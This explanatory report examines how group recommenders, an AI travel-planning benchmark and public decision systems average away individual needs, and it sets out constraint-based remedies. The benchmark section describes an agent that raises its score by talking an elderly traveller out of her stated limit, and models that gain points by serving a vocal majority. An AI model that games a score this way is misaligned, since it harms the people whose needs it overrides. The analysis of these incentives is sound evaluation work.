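A language model can read a sentence such as "Ana uses a wheelchair", which none of the five formulas can take as input. But much of the research on language models as group recommenders gives them only tables of ratings.

Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity*, tested whether models could correctly apply a rule they were given. They invented 1,000 groups of two, four or eight people, with random ratings for 5 to 50 options. Four small models that can run on a local computer received the ratings and a description of one rule, and had to name the winning option. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one of the true winners.

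Phi4 was the most accurate of the four models, with 83% of its answers correct, followed by Mistral with 73% and Llama and Gemma with 56% each. Phi4 made almost no mistakes with up to 80 ratings, but all four models got worse from 100 ratings on. Six friends rating 17 restaurants would produce 102. Across the four models, accuracy was lowest, at 58%, for least misery, which tries to avoid making anyone miserable by picking the option whose lowest rating is highest. It was highest, at 82%, for "most pleasure", which picks the option with the highest single rating.

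How the task was presented made a large difference. With 50 options, Phi4's accuracy rose from 57% to 85% when the prompt included three worked examples. Asking the model to explain its answer barely helped. With 400 ratings, Phi4 was right 40% of the time when the prompt listed the ratings by option, and 16% when it listed them by person.

These results are a good reason not to leave the arithmetic to a small model. They matter less for an assistant that can run code, because code can find the lowest of 400 numbers without error. But correct arithmetic wouldn't solve Ana's problem, because an assistant that averages correctly still books the Loft.

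A newer system uses a model to choose a rule for each group. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2026), in *Consensus vs. Dissent*, trained the model on 288 people's judgements of whether a group's recommendation was fair, would satisfy the members and would win their agreement. For each new group, the system works out what six rules would recommend, predicts how people would judge each result, and presents the one with the best predicted judgements. A further 284 participants each judged recommendations from either the new system or one of the six rules, on a scale from −3 to +3. The new system averaged 0.82 for fairness, compared with 0.51 for the sum of ratings and 0.48 for least misery, but the overall differences between rules on fairness were not statistically significant.

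Ana's group resembles what the researchers call a minority group, in which all but one person give similar ratings. For the four minority groups in the study, the system chose the sum twice and turn-taking twice, and never least misery. Four groups are too few to establish a pattern, but neither rule would help Ana much. If the friends took turns choosing among the four original restaurants, Ben and Guests 4, 5 and 6 would all pick the Loft. Ana would use her turn to pick the Noodle bar, where Ben can't safely eat.

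The people whose judgements trained the model saw ratings without reasons. They could say what looked fair when one person disliked a restaurant, but had no chance to say whether their answer would change if that person couldn't get through the door. Yaari and Bar-Hillel's experiment suggests it might, so a model trained on ratings alone may well misjudge what people would think fair in Ana's case.

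Training a model on the choices groups make has a similar weakness. In *Predicting Group Choices from Group Profiles*, Emamgholizadeh, Delić and Ricci (2023) used data on 79 groups (282 people) that had each picked a travel destination. Their model predicted the groups' choices better than the standard rules did. But it uses one combined score per destination, so an individual's objection is included in the total before training begins. It also learns to predict whatever the groups chose, even if the choice left somebody out. Emamgholizadeh and colleagues suggest using the prediction as a starting point for finding fairer options, which would still require a measure of fairness that takes needs into account.

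### A travel benchmark that adds up points

Real assistants have to find out what people want before they can apply any rule. *GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the first benchmark that tests this for group trips. Its 650 tasks are based on Chinese map data, real ticket prices and anonymised profiles of real users. Each task involves two to six people, from couples to three-generation families, visiting one to three cities for two to seven days.

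The AI agent being tested joins a group chat in which another language model plays the travellers. It has to question them, look up trains and opening hours, settle their conflicts and write a single itinerary. Seventy-seven percent of the tasks contain at least one conflict, most often over food.

Each of a traveller's wishes has one of four strengths. An itinerary gains 2 points for including something a traveller *must* have and 1 point for something they *prefer*. It loses 2 points for including something they *reject* and 1 point for something they would *avoid*. The score doesn't change when the itinerary leaves out a "must" or respects a rejection. Travellers also have limits on budget, sights per day and active hours per day, and the itinerary loses 2 points for each limit it exceeds.

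If uᵢ is traveller i's total and N is the number of travellers, then

group utility = (1/N) × [Σᵢ uᵢ − Σₑ (Kₑ − 1)]

group fairness = 100 × (lowest uᵢ) / (highest uᵢ)

Here e is each occasion when the plan splits the group, and Kₑ is the number of parties it splits into. Splitting the family in two for an afternoon therefore carries a penalty of 1 point.

Cheng and colleagues also check whether the plan is physically possible. A valid plan must pass all nine of these tests:

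1. Trains or flights cover every journey between cities.
2. The group has exactly one hotel booking for each night.
3. Departure and arrival times are consistent.
4. Nobody has two activities at the same time.
5. Every visit falls within opening hours.
6. Local transport connects each activity to the next.
7. Each day's events are in chronological order.
8. Every item has a cost that matches the data the agent looked up.
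9. Everyone listed belongs to the group, and preschool children have no activities that are physically unreasonable for them.

These are hard constraints. An itinerary that includes one visit to a closed museum is invalid, however many points it earns. The ninth test protects a need, but only for preschool children. A plan that keeps a grandmother on her feet for longer than she said she could manage loses 2 points but remains valid.

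The table of travellers' preferences has fields for budget, transport, pace, hotels, sights and food, but none for mobility, allergies or medical needs. On one of these trips, Ben's allergy would have to be listed under rejected foods, alongside someone else's dislike of hotpot, and the plan would lose the same 2 points for serving either food. If two companions insisted on a restaurant that cooks with peanuts, including it would add 4 points.

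Mobility is named only in the marking criteria for a second language model, which judges the agent's work by marking each of five qualities from 1 to 5. One of these, the humanity of the plan, covers the mobility of elderly travellers along with meals and rest, variety, an efficient route and local flavour. Losing one mark for humanity lowers the judge's score by about 5 points out of 100 and leaves group utility unchanged. Cheng and colleagues describe accommodation for elderly travellers as one of the "soft requirements" that their fixed rules can't capture.

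Three-generation families of six are the most common type of group in the benchmark. Suppose two members of such a family must see a hilltop temple, the others have no preference about it, and the visit would take the grandmother over her daily limit once. The table compares three plans against leaving the temple out.

| Plan | Change in points | Change in group utility |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone goes, and she exceeds her limit | 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 | +0.33 |
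| She spends the afternoon apart from the others | 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 | +0.50 |
| She agrees to raise her limit, and everyone goes | 2 + 2 = 4 | +0.67 |

By this measure, a plan that exhausts the grandmother is better than one that skips the temple. Letting her rest elsewhere is better still, which seems sensible if she doesn't mind missing the outing. But an agent scores highest if it talks her out of her limit, because the benchmark scores each plan against the travellers' wishes after any compromise, and the travellers its designers marked as flexible tend to agree when asked. A real grandmother might also agree, but the climb would still be just as hard on her knees.

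Sometimes the agent can't separate the travellers, because everyone has to share hotels and journeys between cities. If two relatives insist on flying and the grandmother refuses because her doctor advised against it, putting her on the plane raises group utility by 0.33 compared with a train that nobody objects to.

The fairness score does respond to such cases. If all six travellers had 10 points before the temple visit, the score would fall from 100 to 67 when the grandmother exceeded her limit, and to 83 when she rested. It would also fall to 67 if she stayed within her limit but had to eat a dish she couldn't stand. But the agent's instructions don't mention this score. Under those instructions, the agent should produce a plan that satisfies everyone as far as possible, and its goal is to "maximize the total score".

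Cheng and colleagues tested nine models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest group utility, at 10.47, and correctly recorded 64% of the travellers' wishes. None of the others recorded more than 31%. An agent can't plan around a limit it never discovers. These figures may be worse than they would be with real travellers, because the simulated ones were told not to volunteer their wishes unless a proposal broke a strong one, whereas a real person with a severe allergy would probably mention it sooner.

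At most 12% of any model's plans were valid, but this shows little about needs because by far the most common fault was a missing entry for transport within a city. The fairness scores are more relevant. No model reached 55 out of 100 overall, and fairness fell from about 75 in groups of two to about 35 in groups of six, while group utility rose. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models collect points by satisfying a vocal majority. Part of the decline is probably arithmetic, because the lowest and highest of six scores usually lie further apart than two scores do. The instruction to maximise the total may also have contributed.

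Models released since then will probably question travellers more thoroughly and omit fewer bus rides. But with the same scoring, a better planner would also be more likely to find that taking the grandmother up to the temple raises the score by 0.33.

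## Public systems that averaged needs away

Governments and companies were making calculations like these long before anyone built a group assistant, to decide which medical treatments to fund, how many hours of home care to provide and when schools should open. These decisions affected thousands of people who mostly never met, so none of them closely resembles six friends choosing a restaurant. But lawsuits, official letters and technical papers describe the systems in enough detail to find the step at which a need was left out.

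A public system can average away a person's need in four ways. The designers may never record the need. They may record it but give it so little weight that many small gains to other people outweigh it. They may replace it with the average for a group. Or they may apply one rule to everybody, including people who can't comply with it.

| System | Whose need was at stake | How the need dropped out |
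|---|---|---|
| Oregon's health list, 1990 | Patients who would die without treatment | Priced too low |
| Oregon's health list, 1991 | Patients whom treatment would leave disabled | Replaced by a group average |
| Arkansas home care, 2016 | Disabled people who need help at home | Replaced by a group average |
| Boston school times, 2017 | Families who couldn't rearrange work or childcare | Never recorded |
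| Uber's wait-time fees, 2016 | Riders who need longer to board | Caught by a uniform rule |
| Meta's layoffs, 2026 (alleged) | Employees on medical or family leave | Caught by a uniform rule |

### Oregon and the price of an appendectomy

Medicaid is the American public health insurance program for people with low incomes. The states run it, and the federal government helps fund it. Around 1990, Oregon proposed to extend it to everyone below the federal poverty line and pay for this by covering fewer treatments. A commission would rank every condition-treatment pair, and the state would fund them in order until the money ran out.

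The commission's first draft, in 1990, ranked the pairs by what they cost for each unit of benefit:

score = cost of treatment / (gain in quality of life × years the gain lasts)

Quality of life ran from 0 for death to 1 for full health, and treatments with lower overall scores ranked higher on the list. The draft put capping a tooth above removing an inflamed appendix, although appendicitis can kill. Figures that the physician David Hadorn published in 1991 show how this happened.

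| Treatment | Cost | Gain in quality of life | Years | Cost per unit of benefit | Place on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capping a tooth | $38 | 0.08 | 4 | about $119 | 371 |
| Removing the appendix | $5,744 | 0.97 | 48 | about $123 | 377 |

For the price of one appendectomy, Oregon could cap about 150 teeth. Each cap is worth 0.32 units (0.08 × 4), so 150 of them are worth 48, while the appendectomy is worth 46.6. Each dental patient gains little, but together they gain slightly more than one person gains by staying alive. The other five ratings outweighed Ana's 0 for the Loft in the same way.

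The commission withdrew the draft because of heavy criticism. Defenders of the method could reasonably blame the data. In *Oregon's medicaid ranking and cost-effectiveness*, Tengs, Meyer and colleagues compared the 1990 list with estimates from published economic studies and found a rank correlation of −0.08, where 1 would mean that the two orders matched and 0 that they were unrelated. Because the list tracked real cost-effectiveness so poorly, it is weak evidence about what the formula would do with good figures.

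Better figures might well have moved the appendectomy above the tooth cap, but the formula would still let a minor treatment outrank a life-saving one whenever the minor treatment was cheap enough. If a cap cost $20, for example, capping would come to about $63 per unit of benefit, roughly half the figure for an appendectomy. Hadorn thought people objected to the list because they felt a strong duty to save a life that is in danger if it can be saved, which he called the rule of rescue, and correcting the price of dental work would not satisfy that duty.

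### What strangers think of disability

The commission's next list, in 1991, started from broad categories of care. Treatments that prevented death and led to full recovery came first, ahead of those that prevented death without full recovery. This helped patients with appendicitis and disadvantaged people who could be saved but would not fully recover.

Oregon needed federal permission because its plan departed from Medicaid's normal rules. The US Department of Health and Human Services refused on August 3, 1992, eight days after new parts of the Americans with Disabilities Act took effect. *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List* (Terdal, 2024) reproduces the department's letter and legal analysis.

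The department objected mainly to a telephone survey in which Oregon had asked residents how bad various symptoms and limitations would be. Oregon used the answers to score the quality of life that each treatment would leave a patient with. People without a disability consistently rate life with that disability lower than people who have it do. Oregon's commission had noticed the same pattern among its respondents, who considered a problem less severe if they had experienced it. The department concluded that the survey "quantifies stereotypic assumptions about persons with disabilities".

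Suppose callers score life with a paralysed leg at 0.6 on average, while people who have a paralysed leg score it at 0.9. An operation that gives a patient ten more years of life but leaves one leg paralysed is then worth 6 units by the callers' scores and 9 by the patients'. If the state ranks treatments by the callers' average, the operation looks a third less valuable, and patients who need it to survive have a weaker claim to it.

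Oregon's lawyers replied that the survey had only a limited influence on the list. The department answered with the state's own statistics, which showed that replacing every survey score with a constant 0.5 would have moved more than 120 services at least 30 places, more than 50 services at least 50 places, and one service 161 places. Many of those moves wouldn't have changed anybody's treatment, since a service that slips from line 170 to line 200 is still well above the cut-off. But the department thought Oregon was unlikely to be able to show that the survey made no difference to who got care unless the state funded the entire list every year.

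The department also objected to adjustments that the commissioners had made by hand. They had moved services up or down the list according to values such as "ability to function", which again favoured people who would recover completely. They had also excluded patients because of one diagnosis. The list covered liver transplants for cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver, at line 366, but put them at line 690, below the cut-off, if alcohol had caused the scarring. The department found no medical reason for the gap. It suggested that Oregon assess each patient instead, under a rule like Medicare's. Medicare, the federal insurance that mainly serves older people, paid for such a transplant if the patient had enough social support to stay in alcohol rehabilitation.

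The refusal also left many poor people, including disabled people, without health coverage for longer. Oregon's governor, Barbara Roberts, criticised it publicly, and Louis Sullivan, the federal health secretary, agreed with her that the plan would cover these people. Someone who cares only about total health could reasonably have wanted the flawed list approved at once and corrected later.

After a short delay, federal officials approved a revised plan in March 1993. Oregon had dropped the survey scores and given priority to preventing death. Since 2008, the state has sorted services into nine ranked categories that give more weight to prevention and to managing chronic disease, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritization Methodology* (2013). The original argument was still going in February 2024, when Terdal thanked an Oregon House committee for supporting a bill to ban from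 the ranking quality-adjusted life years, the modern version of the 1990 unit of benefit.

Oregon at least published its lists before using them, so anyone could see that a tooth cap ranked six places above an appendectomy and complain before any patient lost coverage.

### Care hours by category in Arkansas

Disabled people in Arkansas had no such warning. The state's Attendant Care programme pays for helpers who get people out of bed and help them wash, dress and eat. Until 2016, a nurse visited each person and judged how many hours of help they needed. After that, nurses still visited but no longer decided the hours. They entered answers to a long questionnaire, software sorted each person into one of a fixed set of groups, and the group determined the hours.

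Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help with nearly everything, went from 56 hours of help a week to 32. She and others like her had the same disabilities and homes as before. According to Justia's summary of the state Supreme Court's decision in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), those who sued alleged that the change had cut their hours by an average of 43%. They presumably lost more than most, so that figure can't be taken as the average for the whole programme.

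The questionnaire recorded a great deal about each person, but the state then gave everyone in the same group the same hours, however much they differed. Suppose three people in one group need 20, 30 and 55 hours a week. If the state gives each of them the average, 35, it provides exactly as many hours as the three need in total, so a budget report would show no shortfall. The first person has 15 hours to spare, but the third is 20 hours short, so for nearly three hours a day she has nobody to help her to the toilet.

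The state had a serious argument for the change. Under the old system, two people with much the same needs could get different hours because one had a more generous nurse, whereas software gives the same answer to the same inputs. But this consistency is only fair if people with the same inputs need the same help, and the programme gave the nurse no way to say that the inputs didn't capture someone's needs.

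The litigation also revealed that the software mishandled cerebral palsy, which reduced the hours of many people who had it, and that a vendor had installed a version of the algorithm that ignored some diabetes-related problems. People receiving care could not have spotted either error, because their letters gave only a new number of hours. Correcting the code would have helped those affected, but their hours would still have been a group average, only for a more suitable group.

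A trial judge ordered the state to stop cutting the plaintiffs' hours while the case went on, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld the order in November 2017. It agreed that the plaintiffs were likely to win and that they faced irreparable harm, meaning harm that money awarded later can't repair, such as a winter without enough help. In 2018, the trial judge struck down the new rule because the state had adopted it without proper public notice. The courts stopped the system without deciding whether a state may set care hours by group averages. Arkansas later replaced the system with another method of assessment.

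An assistant could easily repeat the error on a smaller scale. If it knows only that Ana uses a wheelchair, it may assume she can do what wheelchair users typically can. Many can get up a single step with a push from a friend, but Ana can't because her powered chair weighs more than 100 kilograms.

### School times for a whole city

American school districts often stagger school opening times so that one bus can serve several schools in a morning. In Boston, this made many teenagers start very early, which doctors consider bad for their sleep and health, while some young children got home late in the afternoon. Changing one school's hours disrupts other schools' buses, so the timetable had stayed almost the same for decades.

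In the winter of 2016, Boston Public Schools launched a competition for better ways to plan its buses and school times. Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, then doctoral students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, won with their professor, Dimitris Bertsimas. Their bus-routing algorithm assigns pupils to stops, joins the stops into routes and allocates a vehicle to each route. It allowed the district to cut its fleet by 7% in the summer of 2017, according to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*. Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses* (2019) reports that it produced in 30 minutes what planners had struggled to do by hand.

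School times were harder because the district asked the team to balance several aims at once: later starts for teenagers, earlier finishes for young children, suitable hours for pupils with special needs, and lower spending on buses. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) describes the method, which estimates the bus costs of each possible timetable and lets the district compare timetables on the other aims.

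The new timetable did well by the district's own measures. Delarue told K-12 Dive that about three-quarters of high-school students would have started at an hour better suited to their age. But almost 85% of the district would have had new start times, according to a summary by Best Practice AI, and some schools would have moved by around two hours. Parents learned in December 2017 of changes planned for the following September. They filled public meetings in protest, and the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the timetable about two weeks after publishing it.

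Some of the protesters liked the old hours. For others, a new start time meant losing a job or paying for care they couldn't afford. A hospital cleaner whose shift starts at seven can't take her six-year-old to school at half past nine, and if school ends early in the afternoon, somebody has to look after the child until she gets home. The optimiser didn't take this into account. It chose one time for each school, and its aims concerned ages, finishing times and buses, so a plan that made her lose her job scored the same as one that let her keep it. The district had surveyed families about which times they preferred, but a parent who hates early mornings and a parent who would be dismissed could have given identical answers, just as Guest 6 and Ana both gave a 0.

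The evidence that needs were lost is weaker here than in Arkansas. The 85% figure counts changes, many of them welcome or harmless, and includes no accounts from people of how a change would have affected them. Best Practice AI adds that the plan would have hurt many Black and Hispanic families, although one of the district's aims was to reduce inequality. That is plausible, since parents in low-paid work tend to have the least control over their hours. But those parents are also the least able to attend a public meeting on a weekday evening, so the size of the protest is a poor guide to who would have suffered.

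The designers had a good reply. "There will always be tradeoffs," Martin told Route Fifty, because even the most powerful computers can't find a perfect solution for a district of Boston's size. Bertsimas and colleagues also pointed out that improvising school times, as districts usually do, can be expensive, unfair and harmful to students' health. Withdrawing the plan kept a timetable that already failed the teenagers, who had long been used to being tired and had no sudden change to protest.

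This reply is right about the old timetable, but it leaves open what the district should have asked for. The same team's bus routes had to respect limits, such as how far a child may walk to a stop, regardless of the savings from breaking them. There was no similar limit on how much a family's schedule could shift. The district could have ruled out shifts of more than an hour, for example, or guaranteed supervised care before and after school to anyone whose hours changed. Either would have used up some of the savings, and the first might have made it impossible to give most teenagers a later start. But with such a limit in the model, officials would have seen these drawbacks in advance instead of discovering parents' objections afterwards.

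### One timer for every Uber rider

In April 2016, the ride-hailing company Uber began to charge passengers for keeping drivers waiting, first in a few American cities and then nationwide. The fee started two minutes after the car arrived and, as Durbin (2021), in *U.S. sues Uber, saying wait fees discriminate against disabled*, explained, it ran until the trip began. It therefore covered the time a passenger spent getting into the car as well as any time spent looking for her shoes. Ana could be waiting at the kerb when her driver pulled up and still owe the fee, because she has to transfer from her chair to the seat and someone has to fold the chair and put it in the boot. (For taxis she uses a lighter, folding one.)

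The same rule applied to every rider, with no averaging, and it was reasonable for most of them because a driver who waits loses money. A charge for lateness also gives people a reason to be punctual, but Ana can't board in two minutes, so for her it works only as an extra charge for being disabled. The same is true of any soft constraint whose penalty falls on the person with the need.

The U.S. Department of Justice sued Uber in November 2021, accusing it of harming many passengers and potential passengers across the country (*Justice Department Sues Uber for Overcharging People with Disabilities*). Uber said the fee was never meant for riders who were ready at the pick-up point but needed more time to get in, and that it refunded them when they complained. It also argued in court that the relevant part of the disability law didn't apply because Uber wasn't the kind of transportation company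 it covers. The department disputed this in February 2022, and the two sides settled that July, before a court had ruled on the dispute.

Under the settlement, Uber agreed to offer compensation to more than 65,000 users, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. This included $1,738,500 for more than a thousand riders who had complained of being charged because of a disability, $500,000 for other affected passengers, and credits worth double the fees for eligible riders who had signed up for a waiver (Fortune, 2022).

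The waiver is the more interesting part for designers of assistants. A rider can certify that she, or someone she often travels with, needs longer to board because of a disability, and Uber then stops charging her for waiting. The two-minute timer still applies to everyone else. Uber only had to let people say that the rule didn't fit them, and believe them. It didn't have to estimate how long each disabled passenger takes, or raise the limit for all riders and make drivers bear the cost.

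Riders must still find out about the waiver and disclose a disability to a company. The waiver also doesn't help a passenger whom a driver refuses to pick up. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Sues Uber for Denying Rides to Passengers with Service Dogs* describes a later suit in which the government sought $125 million for people who had complained of discrimination, including passengers with folding wheelchairs.

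### The claim against Meta

The most recent case is still unproven. In April 2026, Meta announced that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. On July 13, 26 of them sued, alleging that Meta had used software to help choose whom to dismiss and that the software disadvantaged people who had taken medical, parental or family leave.

Sellers (2026), in *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*, reports that the complaint describes productivity scores based on keystrokes, mouse activity, screen content, browsing and messages, dashboards that showed how much each employee used AI tools, and AI-assisted performance reviews. The plaintiffs say Meta didn't pause these systems for employees on approved leave, so their scores fell while they were away. According to the complaint, quoted in CBS News' *26 Meta workers sue over alleged AI-aided layoffs*, an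 employee on leave "by design" can't accumulate many of these scores.

If the allegation is true, medical leave would lower an employee's average. Suppose two employees each earn 100 points in every week they work, and the company looks at the last 26 weeks. One worked throughout and has 2,600 points. The other spent 12 of those weeks recovering from surgery and has 1,400, an average of about 54 a week. Dividing by the 14 weeks she worked would restore her average to 100. The complaint also mentions someone whose disability slows him down while he is at work. That correction wouldn't help him, so a person would need to review his case.

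Ortutay and Olson (2026) report in *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers* that all 26 plaintiffs had taken protected leave and had asked for or received a disability accommodation. Eight women had taken maternity or pregnancy-related leave, and four men had taken parental leave. One man alleges that a manager warned him that taking medical leave would get him selected for the layoffs.

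Meta says the claims lack merit and that people, not AI, made the decisions. Linh Doan, one of its personnel directors, said in a court declaration that business leaders chose whom to lay off by neutral criteria, such as job level, past performance ratings, location and specialised skills, and that nobody's leave or disability played any part. Human decisions can still reflect biased scores, since a manager can rely in good faith on a rating that was low because of an absence. The parties dispute whether any rating at Meta was low for that reason.

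In July, Judge William Orrick refused to halt the layoffs. He found that the case raised "serious questions" but that the plaintiffs hadn't shown they were likely to win. He also held that losing jobs, health cover and leave wasn't irreparable harm, because an arbitrator (a private judge used instead of a court) could award money for them later. The Arkansas court had held that losing care was irreparable harm. But Orrick hesitated over four plaintiffs on work visas, who might have to leave the country within 60 days if they couldn't find another sponsor.

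The plaintiffs' greatest difficulty is getting evidence. Orrick said "they were not in the rooms where it happened", according to an analysis carried by Euronext. Oregon's critics could read the list, and Arkansas's plaintiffs could at least compare their old hours with their new ones. But an employee who loses her job usually sees neither her own score nor her colleagues', so she can't tell whether her absence lowered hers.

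Miller (2026) reported in *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* that Orrick said at an August 24 hearing that the record so far didn't persuade him the former employees were likely to succeed. He thought their claims probably belonged in arbitration, where they could still ask for an independent audit of how Meta chose whom to lay off.

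## Encoding a need as a hard constraint

Oregon could have stopped tooth caps from outranking appendectomies by funding every life-saving treatment as a hard constraint and ranking only the rest by cost. Computer scientists have long used hard constraints to configure products and draw up schedules, and a group assistant can use the same methods to plan a dinner.

### Filtering first, then choosing

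*Explanation in Constraint Satisfaction* (Dev Gupta, Genc and O'Sullivan) defines a *constraint satisfaction problem* as a set of variables, the values each variable can take (its *domain*), and a set of constraints on those values. A solution, or member of the feasible set, gives every variable a value from its domain without breaking any constraint.

Suppose the six friends ask the assistant to settle the day and the menu as well as the restaurant. The problem then has three variables:

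- **Day:** Thursday, Friday or Saturday.
- **Place:** the Loft, the Noodle bar, the Bistro or the Canteen.
- **Menu:** a set menu or sharing plates.

These make 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 possible plans. The assistant first removes every plan that breaks a constraint.

| Constraint | Plans it removes | Plans left |
|---|---|---|
| Step-free entrance, for Ana | All 6 at the Loft | 18 |
| No peanuts in the kitchen, for Ben | All 6 at the Noodle bar | 12 |
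| No dish with a peanut warning, for Ben | 3 with the Bistro's sharing plates, which include a bought-in cake | 9 |
| The place is open | 2 at the Canteen on Saturday | 7 |

The assistant compares ratings only after that. The Bistro has a higher total than the Canteen, so if most of the friends prefer Friday, the assistant books the Bistro's set menu for Friday.

Ana could now still get in even if fifty more guests joined and gave the Loft a 10, or if Guest 5 started rating restaurants out of 1,000. Group size and rating scale can change which of the seven plans wins, but all seven meet both needs.

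Anyone can also check the plan one line at a time, such as whether the entrance is step-free or the kitchen is free of peanuts, without knowing the guests' preferences. *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a planning tool that takes advantage of this. Users write rules in plain language and mark each one as hard or soft. A language model judges the soft rules, and a model checker checks the hard ones. A model checker is a program that tests every possible course of a plan against a logical rule. In user studies, people found the tool more useful when they had both kinds of rule, and they thought hard rules were especially important for a reliable plan. Earlier tools offered only hard rules, which were too rigid, or numerical weights, which confused people because they didn't know what number to choose.

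U-Define lets the user decide which rules are hard, so in a group somebody would still have to separate needs from preferences. Otherwise, Guest 6 could mark "no loud music" as hard and rule out the Bistro.

### How quickly the options run out

Suppose a randomly chosen restaurant meets any given need with probability 0.8, and the needs are independent, so a restaurant that meets one is no more or less likely to meet another. The share of restaurants that meet all of *k* needs is then 0.8ᵏ. The table applies this to a neighbourhood with 50 restaurants.

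| Needs | Share of restaurants that meet them all | Expected number out of 50 | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40 | almost 100% |
| 3 | 51% | 26 | almost 100% |
| 6 | 26% | 13 | almost 100% |
| 10 | 11% | 5 | 99.7% |
| 20 | 1% | 0.6 | 44% |

Six needs are manageable in a city, but in a village with three restaurants, there is only a 60% chance that at least one meets all six. A conference could easily have twenty needs, and its organisers would have to search about 260 venues for a 95% chance of finding one that meets them all.

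A group can lose most of its options and still have nearly as good an evening. If the group's average ratings were spread evenly from 0 to 10 and were unrelated to access, the best of 50 restaurants would score about 9.8 on average, and the best of 13 about 9.3. The loss becomes serious when very few places remain. If only one did, it would score 5 on average.

Real needs are correlated. A new building with a level entrance probably has a wide toilet door too. If the same 80% of restaurants met every need, twenty needs would remove no more restaurants than one does. Other needs conflict, as when the quietest restaurants are in old houses with steps. The share of restaurants that meet each need also matters. A need that only 30% of restaurants meet removes slightly more of them than five independent needs that 80% meet.

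A hard constraint also applies however expensive or inconvenient it is to meet. If the only suitable restaurant is two hours away and costs $200 a head, an assistant that follows the procedure will book it. The friends might reasonably decide to cook at home instead, but only if the assistant tells them the price and travel time before it books.

### Rules that a bad plan can meet

A filter is only as reliable as the data it checks. A website may list the Bistro as "accessible" because its entrance is level. If the toilet door is 65 centimetres wide and Ana's wheelchair is 70, the Bistro passes the filter, but Ana can't use the toilet and has to go home early.

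Official standards don't solve this problem. Tang and Piper (2026), in *Designing for Collective Access*, studied a Californian non-profit that runs water sports for disabled people. One staff member said its website "is not fully accessible even though it's ADA compliant", referring to the Americans with Disabilities Act. An article in *Society and Space* describes a project to map access at Vanderbilt University. Surveyors used a checklist of legal requirements but also answered open questions about what it was like to use each space, so they could record needs that the legal codes leave out, such as fragrance-free rooms.

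An assistant can replace the word "accessible" with measurable conditions on the height of any step, the width of the entrance and the toilet door, and the space under the table. Each extra condition removes more restaurants, and many listings won't have the measurements. A missing measurement should count as a failure until somebody phones the restaurant, because otherwise the least informative listings would look the most accessible.

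People's needs also change, like those of the friend with chronic fatigue. In a dissertation on access in groups, Mack calls an accessible experience "a constantly fluctuating ideal" because people's abilities and surroundings vary.

A plan can meet a constraint by leaving out the person it was meant to protect. "Everyone at the table can get in" is true at the Loft if Ana stays home, and "Ben's meal contains no peanuts" is true if Ben gets no meal. Logicians call such statements *vacuously* true. Yang and colleagues dealt with the same problem when they tested language models. They gave empty replies no credit, because an empty reply would obey any instruction about what not to write.

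The remedy is to add a constraint that the person takes part. The assistant should start by requiring that all six friends attend, and it should require that Ben has a full meal he can eat as well as forbidding peanuts. Meeting schedulers need particular care because many let the organiser mark people as optional. If the father who collects his daughter from nursery at five is marked optional, the late slots become feasible again, and the scheduler can pick one he can't attend while still reporting that the meeting suits every required attendee.

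### When no plan is left

Suppose the friends can meet only on Saturday, when the Canteen is closed. Guest 4 now wants to pay no more than $30, and Guest 6 wants a quiet room.

| Place | Step-free | Safe for Ben | $30 or less | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loft | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Noodle bar | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Bistro | yes | yes | no ($35) | no |

No restaurant meets all four requests, so the problem is infeasible. An assistant that reports only this leaves the friends to guess what to change, and they may well guess that Ana should stay at home. It can do better by finding a *conflict set*, a smallest group of requests that can't all be met together. (In logic, the usual name is a minimal unsatisfiable subset.)

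The simplest way to find which requests conflict is to leave out each one in turn and check whether any restaurant meets the rest. If a restaurant does, the request is part of the conflict, so the assistant puts it back. If none does, the conflict exists without it, so the assistant leaves that request out for the rest of the search.

| Request left out | Does any place meet the rest? | Result |
|---|---|---|
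| Step-free | Yes, the Loft | Put it back |
| Safe for Ben | Yes, the Noodle bar | Put it back |
| Quiet | No | Discard it |
| $30 or less | Yes, the Bistro | Put it back |

The conflict set is therefore "step-free", "safe for Ben" and "$30 or less". This method needs one check per request, which is slow for a large problem. Junker's *QUICKXPLAIN* describes a method that is usually faster. It repeatedly splits the requests in half and holds one half fixed while it searches the other. It also accepts an order of importance, which is useful because a large problem can have far more conflict sets than anyone would want to read.

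Resolving one conflict may not be enough. If Guest 4 agrees to pay $35, the Bistro is still too loud for Guest 6, because "step-free", "safe for Ben" and "quiet" form a second conflict set. Dev Gupta and colleagues make the same point with a car buyer whose choices produce four conflicts. If the buyer sees only one of them, they may give up the roof rack and find the order still fails. To make a solution possible, people have to give up at least one request from every conflict set.

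There are three minimal ways to do this for the dinner. The friends can give up the step-free entrance and go to the Loft, give up Ben's safety and go to the Noodle bar, or give up both the price limit and the quiet room and go to the Bistro. An assistant that tries to break as few requests as possible will choose the Loft or the Noodle bar, since each breaks only one. It again treats needs and preferences alike, even though all four requests began as hard constraints.

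Dev Gupta and colleagues describe a distinction that prevents this. *Background* constraints cannot be relaxed by anybody, and *foreground* constraints are ones that people might give up. The Canteen's opening hours belong in the background. If the assistant puts Ana's and Ben's needs there too, it will never suggest giving them up, and it will find that the price limit and the quiet room must both be dropped.

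The assistant should look for more options before it asks anyone to give something up. It can search a wider area, suggest another weekend, or ask the Bistro to turn down the music. Changing a building can also help sometimes. In 2011, the Toronto engineer Luke Anderson designed a portable wooden ramp for shops with a step at the door and gave away thirteen. Hamraie and Fritsch report in *Crip Technoscience Manifesto* that the project has since distributed more than 1,200. A ramp wouldn't get Ana up the Loft's stairs, but it could make other restaurants in the area accessible to her.

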